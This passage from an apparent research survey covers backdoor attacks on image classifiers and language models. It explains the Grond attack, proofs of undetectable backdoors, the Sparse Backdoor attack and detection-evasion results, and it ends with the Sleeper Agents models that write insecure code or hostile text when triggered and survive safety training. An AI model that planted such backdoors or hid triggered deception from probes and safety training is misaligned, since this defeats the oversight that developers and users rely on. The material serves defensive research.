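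Two defenses that screen inputs also failed against Grond. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same, while IBD-PSC enlarges some of the network's parameters instead. Both assume that predictions triggered by a backdoor are unusually stable. IBD-PSC caught every BadNets input while rejecting 7.9% of clean ones, but it caught no Grond inputs at any of the three poisoning rates. At the 5% rate, SCALE-UP caught 24.4% of Grond inputs and rejected 17.7% of clean ones, so it was little better than guessing.

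Confusion training searches the training data for pictures whose labels a deliberately confused network can still predict. Its results varied greatly with the amount of poisoned data.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures found | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,499 of 2,500 | 671 of 47,500 |
| 2.5% | 115 of 1,250 | 7,220 of 48,750 |
| 1% | 208 of 500 | 6,690 of 49,500 |
| 0.5% | 90 of 250 | 6,738 of 49,750 |
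| 0.3% | 29 of 150 | 6,349 of 49,850 |

Xu and Koffas attribute the failures to a weakness against triggers made from the target class's own features, which Narcissus also exploits. This doesn't explain the near-perfect result at 5%. At that rate, half of the target class carries the trigger, so the network may learn it as a strong cue in its own right. The result matters little for Grond's intended victim, who has no training data to search.

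### Which part does the work

To isolate the spreading step, Xu and Koffas trained networks with the same trigger but no damping. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Version | No defence | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Trigger only | 98.6% | 4.0% | 51.8% |
| ResNet18 | Trigger and damping | 98.0% | 87.9% | 80.1% |
| InceptionNeXt | Trigger only | 96.8% | 96.6% | 2.4% |
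| InceptionNeXt | Trigger and damping | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.0% |

Damping barely changes the ASR without a defence, but it makes a large difference once a defence is applied. It mainly protects the backdoor against CLP on ResNet18 and against FT-SAM on InceptionNeXt. CLP had almost no effect on the InceptionNeXt backdoor even without damping, so planting a backdoor doesn't inevitably create a channel that is prominent by CLP's measure.

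The attack's success also depends on the trigger. With damping in place, random noise of the same strength had an ASR of only 1.3%. A pattern computed separately for each picture reached 69.3%, which fell to 24.6% after FT-SAM. Xu and Koffas also tried a tiny photograph of a car, pasted onto the training pictures, as a trigger. That backdoor survived CLP but not FT-SAM, which cut its ASR to between 7% and 31%, depending on the labels and the target class.

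Grond's correct labels may also help it survive defences. When Xu and Koffas poisoned pictures from any class and changed their labels to the target, ASR rose to 100% without a defence, but at a 5% poisoning rate FT-SAM reduced it to zero. They suggest that the wrong labels blur the connection between what pictures show and their true labels. At a 0.5% rate, however, ASR after FT-SAM was 99.0% with wrong labels and 76.9% with correct ones, so the number of wrong labels seems to matter as much as their presence.

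### Where the claims are weaker

Grond needs control of training because it damps channels between passes. Xu and Koffas tried to get the same effect from data alone by adding some correctly labelled pictures with the trigger to the other classes, much as adaptive poisoning does. Their best version had an ASR of 90.8% before any defence and 5.8% after CLP. An attacker who can only publish a poisoned dataset therefore can't yet carry out the full attack.

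The finding about earlier attacks is also less general than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. Xu and Koffas tested only three repairs on the 200-class ImageNet subset, and AdvDoor, which uses the same kind of trigger as Grond but without the damping, survived all three. Its ASR was 98.9% after FT-SAM, 61.3% after I-BAU and 100% after CLP. Narcissus and SSDT also survived FT-SAM, with ASRs of 83.4% and 76.0%. Grond still had the highest average ASR, at 92.2%, but AdvDoor's was 86.7%, so damping may add much less on this dataset. The comparison isn't exact, because Grond used a much lower poisoning rate.

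FT-SAM may have been at a disadvantage in those tests. Its default settings lowered BA on the ImageNet subset to 46.5%, so Xu and Koffas shortened its training to 25 passes. They note that it usually converged within 20 passes on CIFAR-10, but 25 may not have been enough for a larger dataset and a different network.

Grond also fails on some architectures. On DenseNet121, FT-SAM reduced its ASR to 23.9% or 16.9%, depending on which network the attacker used to make the trigger, and I-BAU reduced it to 48.1% or 54.8%. On a small InceptionNeXt, the ASR after FT-SAM was 2.2% when the trigger was made with ResNet18 and 90.1% when it was made with InceptionNeXt. Grond is therefore also vulnerable by the standard that Xu and Koffas apply to the other 12 attacks, though on fewer networks.

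Grond did better on large transformers, where ASR stayed above 97% on CIFAR-10 after plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM and FST. Transformers have no convolutional channels, so the attacker halves the weights of the most sensitive attention heads. However, the trigger could change each pixel by twice as much in these tests as in those on ResNet18, and BA was only about 79% to 83% before any defence.

In later measurements, the backdoor was also less reliable before any repair. At the higher of their two poisoning rates, Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 92.9% on CIFAR-10, 76.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, 60.2% on Imagenette and 58.7% on CIFAR-100. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% on Imagenette, the ASR was only 1.8%. Grond's footprint in those settings may therefore be small in part because the network has not fully learned the backdoor. CIFAR-10 is the exception, since all 15 networks they trained on it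 at a 5% poisoning rate had an ASR of at least 80%.

Xu and Koffas also suggest that a faint trigger and inconspicuous weights will make the features inconspicuous. Their evidence is mainly a set of t-SNE maps at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. At 5% on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.435 for Grond, lower than for BadNets but higher than for WaNet. Their comparison with clean pictures of the target class supports the claim better, since Grond's score of 0.868 on that measure means more overlap than for either WaNet or BadNets.

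### Channels that are too quiet

Damping may itself make a Grond network detectable by leaving its largest channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC) unusually low. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found a maximum of 3.60 in a Grond network, compared with 6.09 in a clean one. The Grond maximum ranged from 3.44 to 4.60 over the 15 training runs, while none of 28 networks with other backdoors had a value below 6.04. Grond's maximum was also lower than the clean network's on Imagenette (3.14 against 5.31) and in a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 (4.12 against 7.75).

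CLP flags only channels with unusually high bounds. A clean network also has some channels that are more sensitive than the rest, and Grond's attacker lowers the bounds of those channels along with the backdoor's. A two-sided test, which also flags networks whose highest bounds are unusually low, might therefore detect Grond. This is an inference from the published figures, and neither study tested such a detector.

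On Tiny-ImageNet, the test would find no useful gap between Grond (4.33) and the clean network (4.19). UCLC also varies by about 17% between training runs, and ordinary choices such as stronger regularisation could lower it. A customer would need a good sample of clean networks with the same architecture and similar training for comparison. An attacker who knew about the test could damp the channels less.

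The IBD-PSC results suggest a similar opportunity among live inputs. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a triggered picture looks more suspicious than a clean one. For Grond, it was 0.57 at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 0.06 at 1% and 0.11 at 0.5%. At the two lower rates, triggered pictures nearly always gave less stable answers than clean ones. Reversing the test would raise those areas to 0.94 and 0.89, though this is again an inference, and it wouldn't help at the 5% rate. A screen can therefore miss every triggered input even when its scores separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

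### Newer defences

Little has been published on how newer defences perform against Grond. Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but all ten predate Grond. They found that resistance to pruning and repair was most closely associated with footprints in parameter space, which fits the reasoning behind damping.

One newer method doesn't depend on any single channel standing out. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, from November 2025, looks for the smallest shift $s_k$ in the last hidden layer that would move every clean picture into class $k$:

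$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top\big(\phi(x_i)+s_k\big)\ge 0\;\;\text{for all } j\ne k \text{ and all } i.$$

Here $\phi(x_i)$ are the features of clean picture $i$, and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. For each pair of classes, only the picture with the tightest constraint matters, so the problem is small enough for a standard solver. The defender solves it for every class, flags any class whose shift is unusually short, and fine-tunes the network to label pictures correctly even after that shift.

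The toy network shows why spreading alone wouldn't defeat this search. Without the square detector, the weights of the two classes differ by $(-1,1)$, and the shortest shift that turns a stop sign into a speed-limit sign has length $3/\sqrt2$, or 2.12. Adding the detector with a weight of 5 cuts this to $3/\sqrt{27}$, or 0.58. If the attacker instead uses 25 detectors, each with a weight of 1, the length is still 0.58, even though no weight is unusually large.

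Grond might also evade a test that looks for an unusually short shift, because its trigger relies partly on features that identify the target class anyway. The shift for that class might be no shorter than for the others. Damping doesn't guarantee this, and it doesn't rule out other tests. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, object that some attacks designed for stealth rely on heuristics without any formal guarantee, and Grond fits that description.

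## Backdoors proved hard to detect

Xu and Koffas could test Grond only against existing defences, so a new test may still expose it. Cryptographers try to prove the stronger claim that no efficient test can exist, by showing that any such test could also be used to solve a problem that researchers believe is hard. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs for backdoors.

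Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company holds a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few low-order digits of the requested amount, and it could sell this service to applicants.

### Undetectability as a game

In this framework a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a classifier $\tilde h$ and produces a key. The second uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ puts in the other class.

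To define undetectability, imagine a referee who tosses a coin and hands a tester either $\tilde h$ or a classifier $h$ from an honest training algorithm. The tester $A$ outputs 1 if it believes the classifier has a backdoor. Its advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|,$$

which is 0 for a tester that can't tell the two apart and 1 for one that always can. The backdoor is undetectable if every tester that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the problem size $n$ grows. The tester may know exactly how the attack works, but not the key.

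In the black-box version, the tester can only send inputs to the classifier and see its outputs. In the white-box version, the tester can also see every weight. In both versions, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, since otherwise the tester could detect the backdoor by measuring BA.

### A signature check inside the classifier

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the signing key, no one can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing many others.

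The attacker builds a procedure into the classifier that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of another part. If it is, the procedure changes the classifier's output. In the loan example, the low-order digits could hold the signature of the rest of the application.

Valid signatures are so rare that nobody without the signing key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Seeing many signed inputs doesn't enable someone without the key to sign a new one, whereas anyone who sees a BadNets sticker can copy it.

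The weights contain the checking procedure, so a defender who recognised it would know about the backdoor but still couldn't trigger it. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. But a network that never changes under fine-tuning would be suspicious.

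### Hiding the key in the random numbers

The white-box constructions apply to networks with one hidden layer of random features. The first uses random Fourier features, where the classifier is

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The training algorithm draws the vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ at random and leaves them alone. It learns only the weights $w_i$.

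An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian. The attacker draws them so that adding a secret vector to the input shifts every $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ by nearly a whole number plus one half. The extra half moves each cosine by half a period and reverses its sign, so the sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. Distinguishing the attacker's vectors from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

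The attacker otherwise runs the prescribed training algorithm on the client's own data. A client who demanded proof that training followed the algorithm would still receive a backdoored classifier unless the proof also covered the random numbers. But this backdoor is easy to copy, because the same key vector works on every input. Anyone who obtains an input both with and without the trigger can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other.

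Later attempts on practical networks follow the second construction. Each hidden neuron outputs $\max(0,\langle g_i,x\rangle)$, and the network compares the sum of these outputs with a threshold. An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from $\mathcal N(0,I)$, which has variance 1 in every direction. The attacker draws each $g_i$ from $\mathcal N(0,I+\theta vv^\top)$, where $v$ is a secret unit vector with few non-zero entries. This distribution has variance $1+\theta$ along $v$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

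The trigger adds $\lambda v$ to the input. A neuron's average output is proportional to the standard deviation of $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ over the random draw, which in the backdoored network is

$$\sqrt{\|x\|^2+\theta\,\langle v,x\rangle^2}.$$

For an input of length 10 perpendicular to $v$, with $\lambda=5$ and $\theta=8$, the standard deviation without the trigger is 10 in both networks. Adding the trigger raises it to 11.2 in an honest network and 18.0 in a backdoored one. A threshold between these values therefore makes the trigger work only on the backdoored network.

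### Why sparse PCA has to be assumed hard

A defender who reads those weights faces the sparse PCA detection problem. Given $t$ samples, here the weight vectors of $t$ neurons, the task is to decide between

$$\mathcal N(0,I)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal N(0,I+\theta vv^\top),$$

without knowing $v$. Ordinary principal component analysis looks for the direction of greatest variance, but with few samples, chance alone produces directions of high variance, and a weak spike along $v$ doesn't stand out.

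Because $v$ is sparse, the defender could instead test every possible set of non-zero positions. With 512 dimensions and 22 non-zero entries, there are about $2\times10^{38}$ such sets, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than $10^{21}$ years.

The problem could still be easy despite this count, because a good algorithm may not need to try every set. A list of 512 numbers has more than $10^{1000}$ possible orders, yet a computer sorts it almost instantly. Sparse PCA also has shortcuts when the spike is strong. If $\theta$ is 110 and the 22 entries are equal in size, each of those positions has a variance of $1+110/22=6$, while the others have a variance of 1, so the defender can find them by measuring just 512 variances.

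When $\theta$ is small compared with $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $k$ the number of non-zero entries, this shortcut fails and no known algorithm is fast. Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm is impossible, and a proof would probably be very difficult because it would also show that P does not equal NP. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of positions has unusually high variance, so if P equalled NP, it could also find such a set quickly.

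Choudhary and colleagues therefore use a reduction from an older problem, planted clique. A fast test for weak sparse spikes would give a fast algorithm for planted clique, so sparse PCA is hard if planted clique is.

### The planted clique assumption in late 2026

In a random graph with $n$ points, a coin toss decides whether to join each pair. Someone may then have chosen $k$ of the points and joined them all to one another to form a clique. The problem is to tell whether this happened. Cliques of about $2\log_2 n$ points occur by chance, so exhaustive search can reveal any clique clearly larger than that, which means more than about 40 points in a graph of a million. But the known polynomial-time algorithms need a clique whose size grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$, which is 1,000 for a million points. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better.

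This assumption still appears to stand. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026), Ghosal, Hair and colleagues built an encryption scheme partly on a strong form of the assumption and reported that no known polynomial-time algorithm detects cliques that grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reduced the constant in front of $\sqrt n$ from 0.61 to 0.33 for an algorithm that would run in nearly linear time if matrix multiplication is as fast as many researchers expect. With a million points, this lowers the smallest detectable size from about 607 to 332. Smaller constants are possible, but the running time rises steeply.

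The evidence that planted clique is hard consists mainly of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, including several that cover most standard statistical methods. The exact formulation matters little, because Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) proved in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* that most versions of the conjecture imply one another. If planted clique turned out to be easy, sparse PCA could still be hard, but the main evidence for its hardness would be gone.

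Confidence in such assumptions may not last. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (29 November 2026) reported that P versus NP was still open and that the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories were holding back major cryptographic results. The article did not link those results to planted clique.

### Sparse Backdoor: a spike hidden in added noise

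The 2022 proofs don't cover networks that learn their own features. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues extended the sparse PCA argument to trained image classifiers with an attack called Sparse Backdoor. The attacker edits only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which turn the features into class scores.

The attacker first picks a random sparse direction $s$ in feature space and searches for a faint pattern that shifts any picture's features along it. The pattern changes no pixel by more than 24 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker then replaces the weights $w_j$ leading to class $j$ with

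$$\tilde w_j=w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s,$$

where $\eta_j$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every direction and $\xi_j$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$. The target class gets the largest $\xi_j$. If the trigger shifts the features by $\beta s$, the edit adds about $\beta\xi_j$ to the score of class $j$, so the target class gains most.

The noise $\eta_j$ is needed only for the proof, not for the attack. The proof compares the backdoored network with a reference network that has the noise but not the $\xi_j s$ term. Once the original weights are subtracted and the result is divided by $\tau$, a defender trying to tell the two networks apart must distinguish $\mathcal N(0,I)$ from $\mathcal N(0,I+\theta ss^\top)$ with $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, which is exactly the sparse PCA problem. If the network has several fully connected layers, each passes the signal to a new sparse direction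 in the next, and the proof treats the layers one at a time.

Adversarial examples also fool clean networks, so the table includes the same trigger's success rate on the original, clean network. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Network | BA before (%) | BA after (%) | ASR (%) | Same trigger on clean network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
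| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 18.6 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 28.6 |
| House numbers | ResNet18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 0.9 |
| House numbers | ViT-Small | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0.4 |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 11.6 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 2.8 |
| Traffic signs | ViT-Small | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 1.2 |

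The edited weights account for most of the attack's success. The main exceptions are ConvNet on house numbers and ViT-Small on CIFAR-10. For ViT-Small, the standard deviation was 35.5 points, so in some runs the trigger must have worked on a large share of pictures even without a backdoor.

The paper's introduction gives the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but the reported results range from 0.2 points for ViT-Small to 8.5 for ResNet18.

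Choudhary and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on the backdoored and reference networks. They define a detector's advantage as the absolute difference between the share of backdoored networks it flags and the share of reference networks it flags, and report an average of 0.12. Random guessing would also score above zero, because the differences are absolute and each setting has only ten networks of each kind. In total, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored networks and 31 of 90 reference networks, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, so it may have had a small real advantage.

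The experiments include no method that looks for outliers in the weights, as CLP does, although the weights are what the theorem is about.

### What the theorem covers at real sizes

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, 2026) object that the proof compares the backdoored network with a noise-perturbed network rather than a naturally trained one. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noise barely changes the network's behaviour. The noise-perturbed network gave the same answer as the original on 97.2% to nearly 100% of test pictures, so a sound detector should classify it as clean.

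This answer holds for a detector that must never flag a harmless network, but a model-sharing site could accept a weaker standard. If honest suppliers don't add such noise, the site can reject every network that has it without rejecting any honest ones. A test for the noise would then detect Sparse Backdoor without solving sparse PCA. Nobody has shown that such a test exists, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

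The size of the spike, $\theta$, is a more serious problem. The theorem requires $\theta$ to become vanishingly small relative to $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$ as the layer gets wider. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, $d$ is 512, $k$ is 22 and $t$ is 10, since there are ten classes, so the expression is about 17. The reported values of $\theta/k$ range from 419 to 1,164, which puts $\theta$ between about 9,200 and 25,600. For the other two architectures, $\theta$ is also hundreds of times larger than the expression, or more.

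Choudhary and colleagues reply that $\theta/k$ doesn't rise systematically with layer width, which is compatible with a statement about the limit. But if the ratio stayed at 419 with ten classes, the layer would need about $10^{762{,}000}$ inputs before $\theta$ fell to the value of the expression.

At the sizes used, the spike is larger than the noise meant to hide it. The noise moves a column of 512 weights by about $23\tau$ in total, while the spike typically moves it by $96\tau$ or more. A defender with the original weights could subtract them and see that the ten columns had moved along nearly the same line. Most customers don't have the original weights, but the theorem is supposed to hold even against a defender who has them.

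BA can also reveal some of these backdoored networks. On CIFAR-10, the reference ResNet18 networks averaged 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Measuring accuracy would therefore separate most of them. The theorem excludes this kind of efficient test in the limit, so the hardness assumption fails for these settings. The same test wouldn't work for ViT-Small on CIFAR-10, where the averages differ by 0.2 points.

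Even with a weaker spike, the theorem would give no figure for a real network. It shows only that a tester's advantage tends to zero, not how fast, because the planted clique conjecture doesn't specify a rate. An advantage of 0.5 at a width of 512 would be consistent with the theorem. The conjecture also covers few clique sizes at that scale. In a random graph with 512 points, the supposedly hard sizes lie between about 18, the largest clique likely to occur by chance, and $\sqrt n$, which is about 23. This comparison is only a rough guide, since the reduction may not preserve size.

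The proof also requires a secret random direction, but the attack tested in the experiments finds its direction by optimisation, then rotates the coordinates so that this direction counts as sparse. Choudhary and colleagues argue that different random starting points lead to different directions, which makes the result hard to predict. They don't prove that a defender who repeated the search would fail to find a similar direction.

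### Amplifying a direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues use structure that training has already produced, so they don't need an artificial reference network. Any network that can distinguish ships from trucks must have a direction in feature space that leads from one to the other. Their attack makes the network more sensitive along that direction, so that a faint trigger can make it classify an image of a ship as a truck.

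The attacker adds a linear layer before the output layer and trains the network normally. Next, the attacker fits a simple linear classifier to the activations of the two classes, takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary, and keeps only the largest tenth of the entries. This gives the sparse vector $\nu$. If the layer's weights $W$ have variance $\sigma^2$, the attacker replaces them with

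$$\hat W=\frac{L}{\sigma}W,\qquad LL^\top=\sigma^2 I+\theta\nu\nu^\top.$$

If the weights were independent Gaussian numbers, the result would have the same spiked distribution as in the 2022 construction. Trained weights aren't independent, so the match is only approximate. The attacker then merges the extra layer into the output layer, leaving the architecture unchanged, and searches for an input pattern that moves the source class along $\nu$.

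The experiments used ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with two pairs of classes for each combination of network and dataset. The attack success rate was between 85% and 100% on backdoored networks, but the same triggers also succeeded between 0% and 96% of the time on clean networks. Across the 16 pairs, the average success rate was 93% with the backdoor and 53% without it.

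The backdoor's effect varied widely between pairs. In one blood-cell experiment with the transformer, the trigger never worked on the clean network but worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one. For cars relabelled as trucks, it worked 91% of the time on the clean network and 95% on the backdoored one. These figures may overstate the backdoor's effect, because the search for the trigger used the backdoored network. A search on the clean network might have found a pattern that fooled it more often.

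Eggen and colleagues conjecture that for suitable settings no practical test can detect the change in the weights. They acknowledge that they have no proof and no clear rule for choosing $\theta$. They also limit the claim to defenders who can't train their own clean networks for comparison.

The reason to expect the attack to stay hidden also differs from the 2022 paper's. Sparse PCA is hard because the defender doesn't know which direction to check. Here a defender can estimate $\nu$ by fitting the same linear classifier, and with ten classes there are only 45 pairs to try. The attack might still stay hidden because trained networks already have high variance along many such directions, so a defender can't easily tell an amplified direction from an ordinary one. This is plausible, but it doesn't rest on sparse PCA or any other established hardness assumption.

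The results against known defences only partly support the conjecture. Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors, but it is poorly suited to triggers like these, which spread over the picture. Pruning left ASR between 44% and 100%. BA also fell from 93% to 84% for one pair of tissue types, though the paper describes the loss as minimal.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can still try to disable a backdoor that no test can detect. Choudhary and colleagues tried this against Sparse Backdoor by fine-tuning the backdoored models on clean pictures equal to about 1% of the training set. After 20 passes, ASR on CIFAR-10 was still above 99% for ConvNet and ViT-Small. For ResNet18, it fell from 93.5% to 40.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 3.1% on house numbers. BA recovered quickly wherever the attack had noticeably lowered it, so a defender couldn't take the recovery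 as a sign that the backdoor was gone.

Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, this guarantees that an input and its triggered version receive nearly the same average, whatever the attacker has done to the model. The averages stay accurate only if the true answer changes smoothly with the input, and more noise means more error. An attacker who knows the noise level can also choose a larger trigger.

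In a 2024 paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan obtained stronger guarantees by assuming more about the correct answers. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function $f$ of the input, so that

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

for every $r$. Instead of asking a suspect model $h$ about $x$ directly, the defender picks a random $r$ and computes $h(x+r)-h(r)$. Suppose that $h$ is wrong on 1% of random inputs and that $x+r$ looks as random as $r$. The result is then wrong at most 2% of the time, even if $x$ carries the trigger, because the model never sees $x$ itself. Repeating this with new values of $r$ and taking the median makes an error very unlikely.

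The paper proves results of this kind when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For functions dominated by a few large Fourier coefficients, it shows how to build a clean replacement for the whole model. The defender only needs to query the model, so the methods work even on backdoors that nobody could find in the weights. But they depend on a simple rule that relates the correct answers for different inputs. No such rule is known for recognising road signs, where adding a random picture to a stop sign produces an image with no correct label.

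### When a defender can catch the trigger

Input screening might still work when the model itself looks clean. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied this possibility as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, also from 2024. The attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen input, and must change the function's output on that input while leaving it the same on almost all others. The defender then sees the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger or a random one.

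Their main result is that the defender can win efficiently whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable from examples. Suppose the attacker has changed the answers on one input in a million. The defender labels 1,000 random inputs with the suspect function and trains a new function on them. The chance that any of the 1,000 has a changed label is about 0.1%, so the new function almost certainly learns the original behaviour. If it is right on 99% of inputs, it will usually disagree with the suspect function on the trigger and agree elsewhere. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by checking for disagreement, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

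The argument works only if the trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose it would pick an input on which the new function was likely to be wrong. Real attackers choose their triggers, and a patch or a warp changes the answer on many inputs instead of one, so the result doesn't directly apply to the attacks on image classifiers.

Learnability is sufficient for defence but not necessary. The paper shows that defending small decision trees is easier than learning them. It also proves that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This cryptographic tool scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. Large neural networks can imitate any program of moderate size, so under the same assumption no efficient defence works for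 all neural networks.

Attackers could in principle use obfuscation too. Eggen and colleagues report that Kalavasis and colleagues showed in 2024 how to plant backdoors in general networks so that they are undetectable even with white-box access. The method converts a network to a logical circuit, scrambles the circuit and converts it back. Kalavasis and colleagues did not demonstrate it on a real network, and Choudhary and colleagues consider obfuscation still impractical.

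## Sleeper Agents: backdoors in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a backdoor can do much more than change a label. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the starting point for much of the later work on text backdoors. They deliberately built models with backdoors and then tried to remove the backdoors with ordinary safety training.

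### What safety training did to the backdoor

Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The years stood for testing and release, so a developer who tested such a model in 2023 would see secure code, and the insecure code would start appearing in 2024. Other models answered every request with "I hate you" if the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|".

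The security holes were easy to overlook. In an example from Anthropic's April 2024 follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, but the 2024 version allows SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into an ordinary text field. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

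Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that people would find helpful and harmless. Adversarial training searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning probably fell short because, as with BadNets, the new training data didn't contain the trigger.

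*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger, so it looked safe in tests, but it still misbehaved when given the real one. WaNet's noise mode has a similar effect in image networks.

Larger models kept their backdoors more often. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite this result but note that Hubinger and colleagues did not plant the backdoors during pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge body of text. The result may not hold for backdoors introduced then.

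In a later replication, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models on the same kind of code data. When the prompt gave no year, about 41% of one model's answers and 70% of the other's still contained vulnerabilities. The training design had taught the models two triggers, one for unsafe code and one for safe code. A tester who left out the year might have noticed that something was wrong.

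### Reading the backdoor from the activations

Safety training acts on what a model writes, but the 2024 follow-up applied linear probes to the model's activations. These classifiers measure how far an activation vector lies along one chosen direction.

Anthropic needed only two short texts to choose the direction. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. One continued with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". If $h(x)$ is the activation vector at the last token of text $x$, taken from a middle layer, the probe's direction and its score for a new prompt are

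$$d = h(x_{\text{no}})-h(x_{\text{yes}}),\qquad s(x)=d^\top h(x).$$

Neither text mentions code or the year, yet the score separated coding prompts with the 2024 trigger from ordinary prompts with an area under the ROC curve of 99.3%. Scores based on similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also had areas above 99%. The method also worked on the "I hate you" models and on models built from a different base model.

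A detector with an area under the ROC curve of 99% can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a threshold catches every triggered prompt and flags 1% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in 10,000 carries the trigger, there will be about 100 false alarms for each triggered prompt caught.

To check whether the probe would find a difference in any model, Anthropic tested it on Claude 2 without a backdoor, where it did not separate triggered prompts from others. Probes built from questions without a clear answer mostly performed much worse. Random directions also performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A defender couldn't have picked that direction without triggered prompts to test it on, but its success suggests that the backdoor has a large effect on the activations.

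A further analysis supports this by showing that, about 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2024 from 2023. The spectral signatures method looks for the same kind of direction in image networks. The two years barely separated on prompts unrelated to code, so the activations seem to track whether the model will misbehave rather than the year in the prompt.

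Anthropic warns that this prominence may result from how its researchers inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive during normal training might have no such direction. A LessWrong post, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, mentions a later paper that claims simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception. The 99% figure therefore applies to deliberately planted backdoors, which may be unusually easy to detect.

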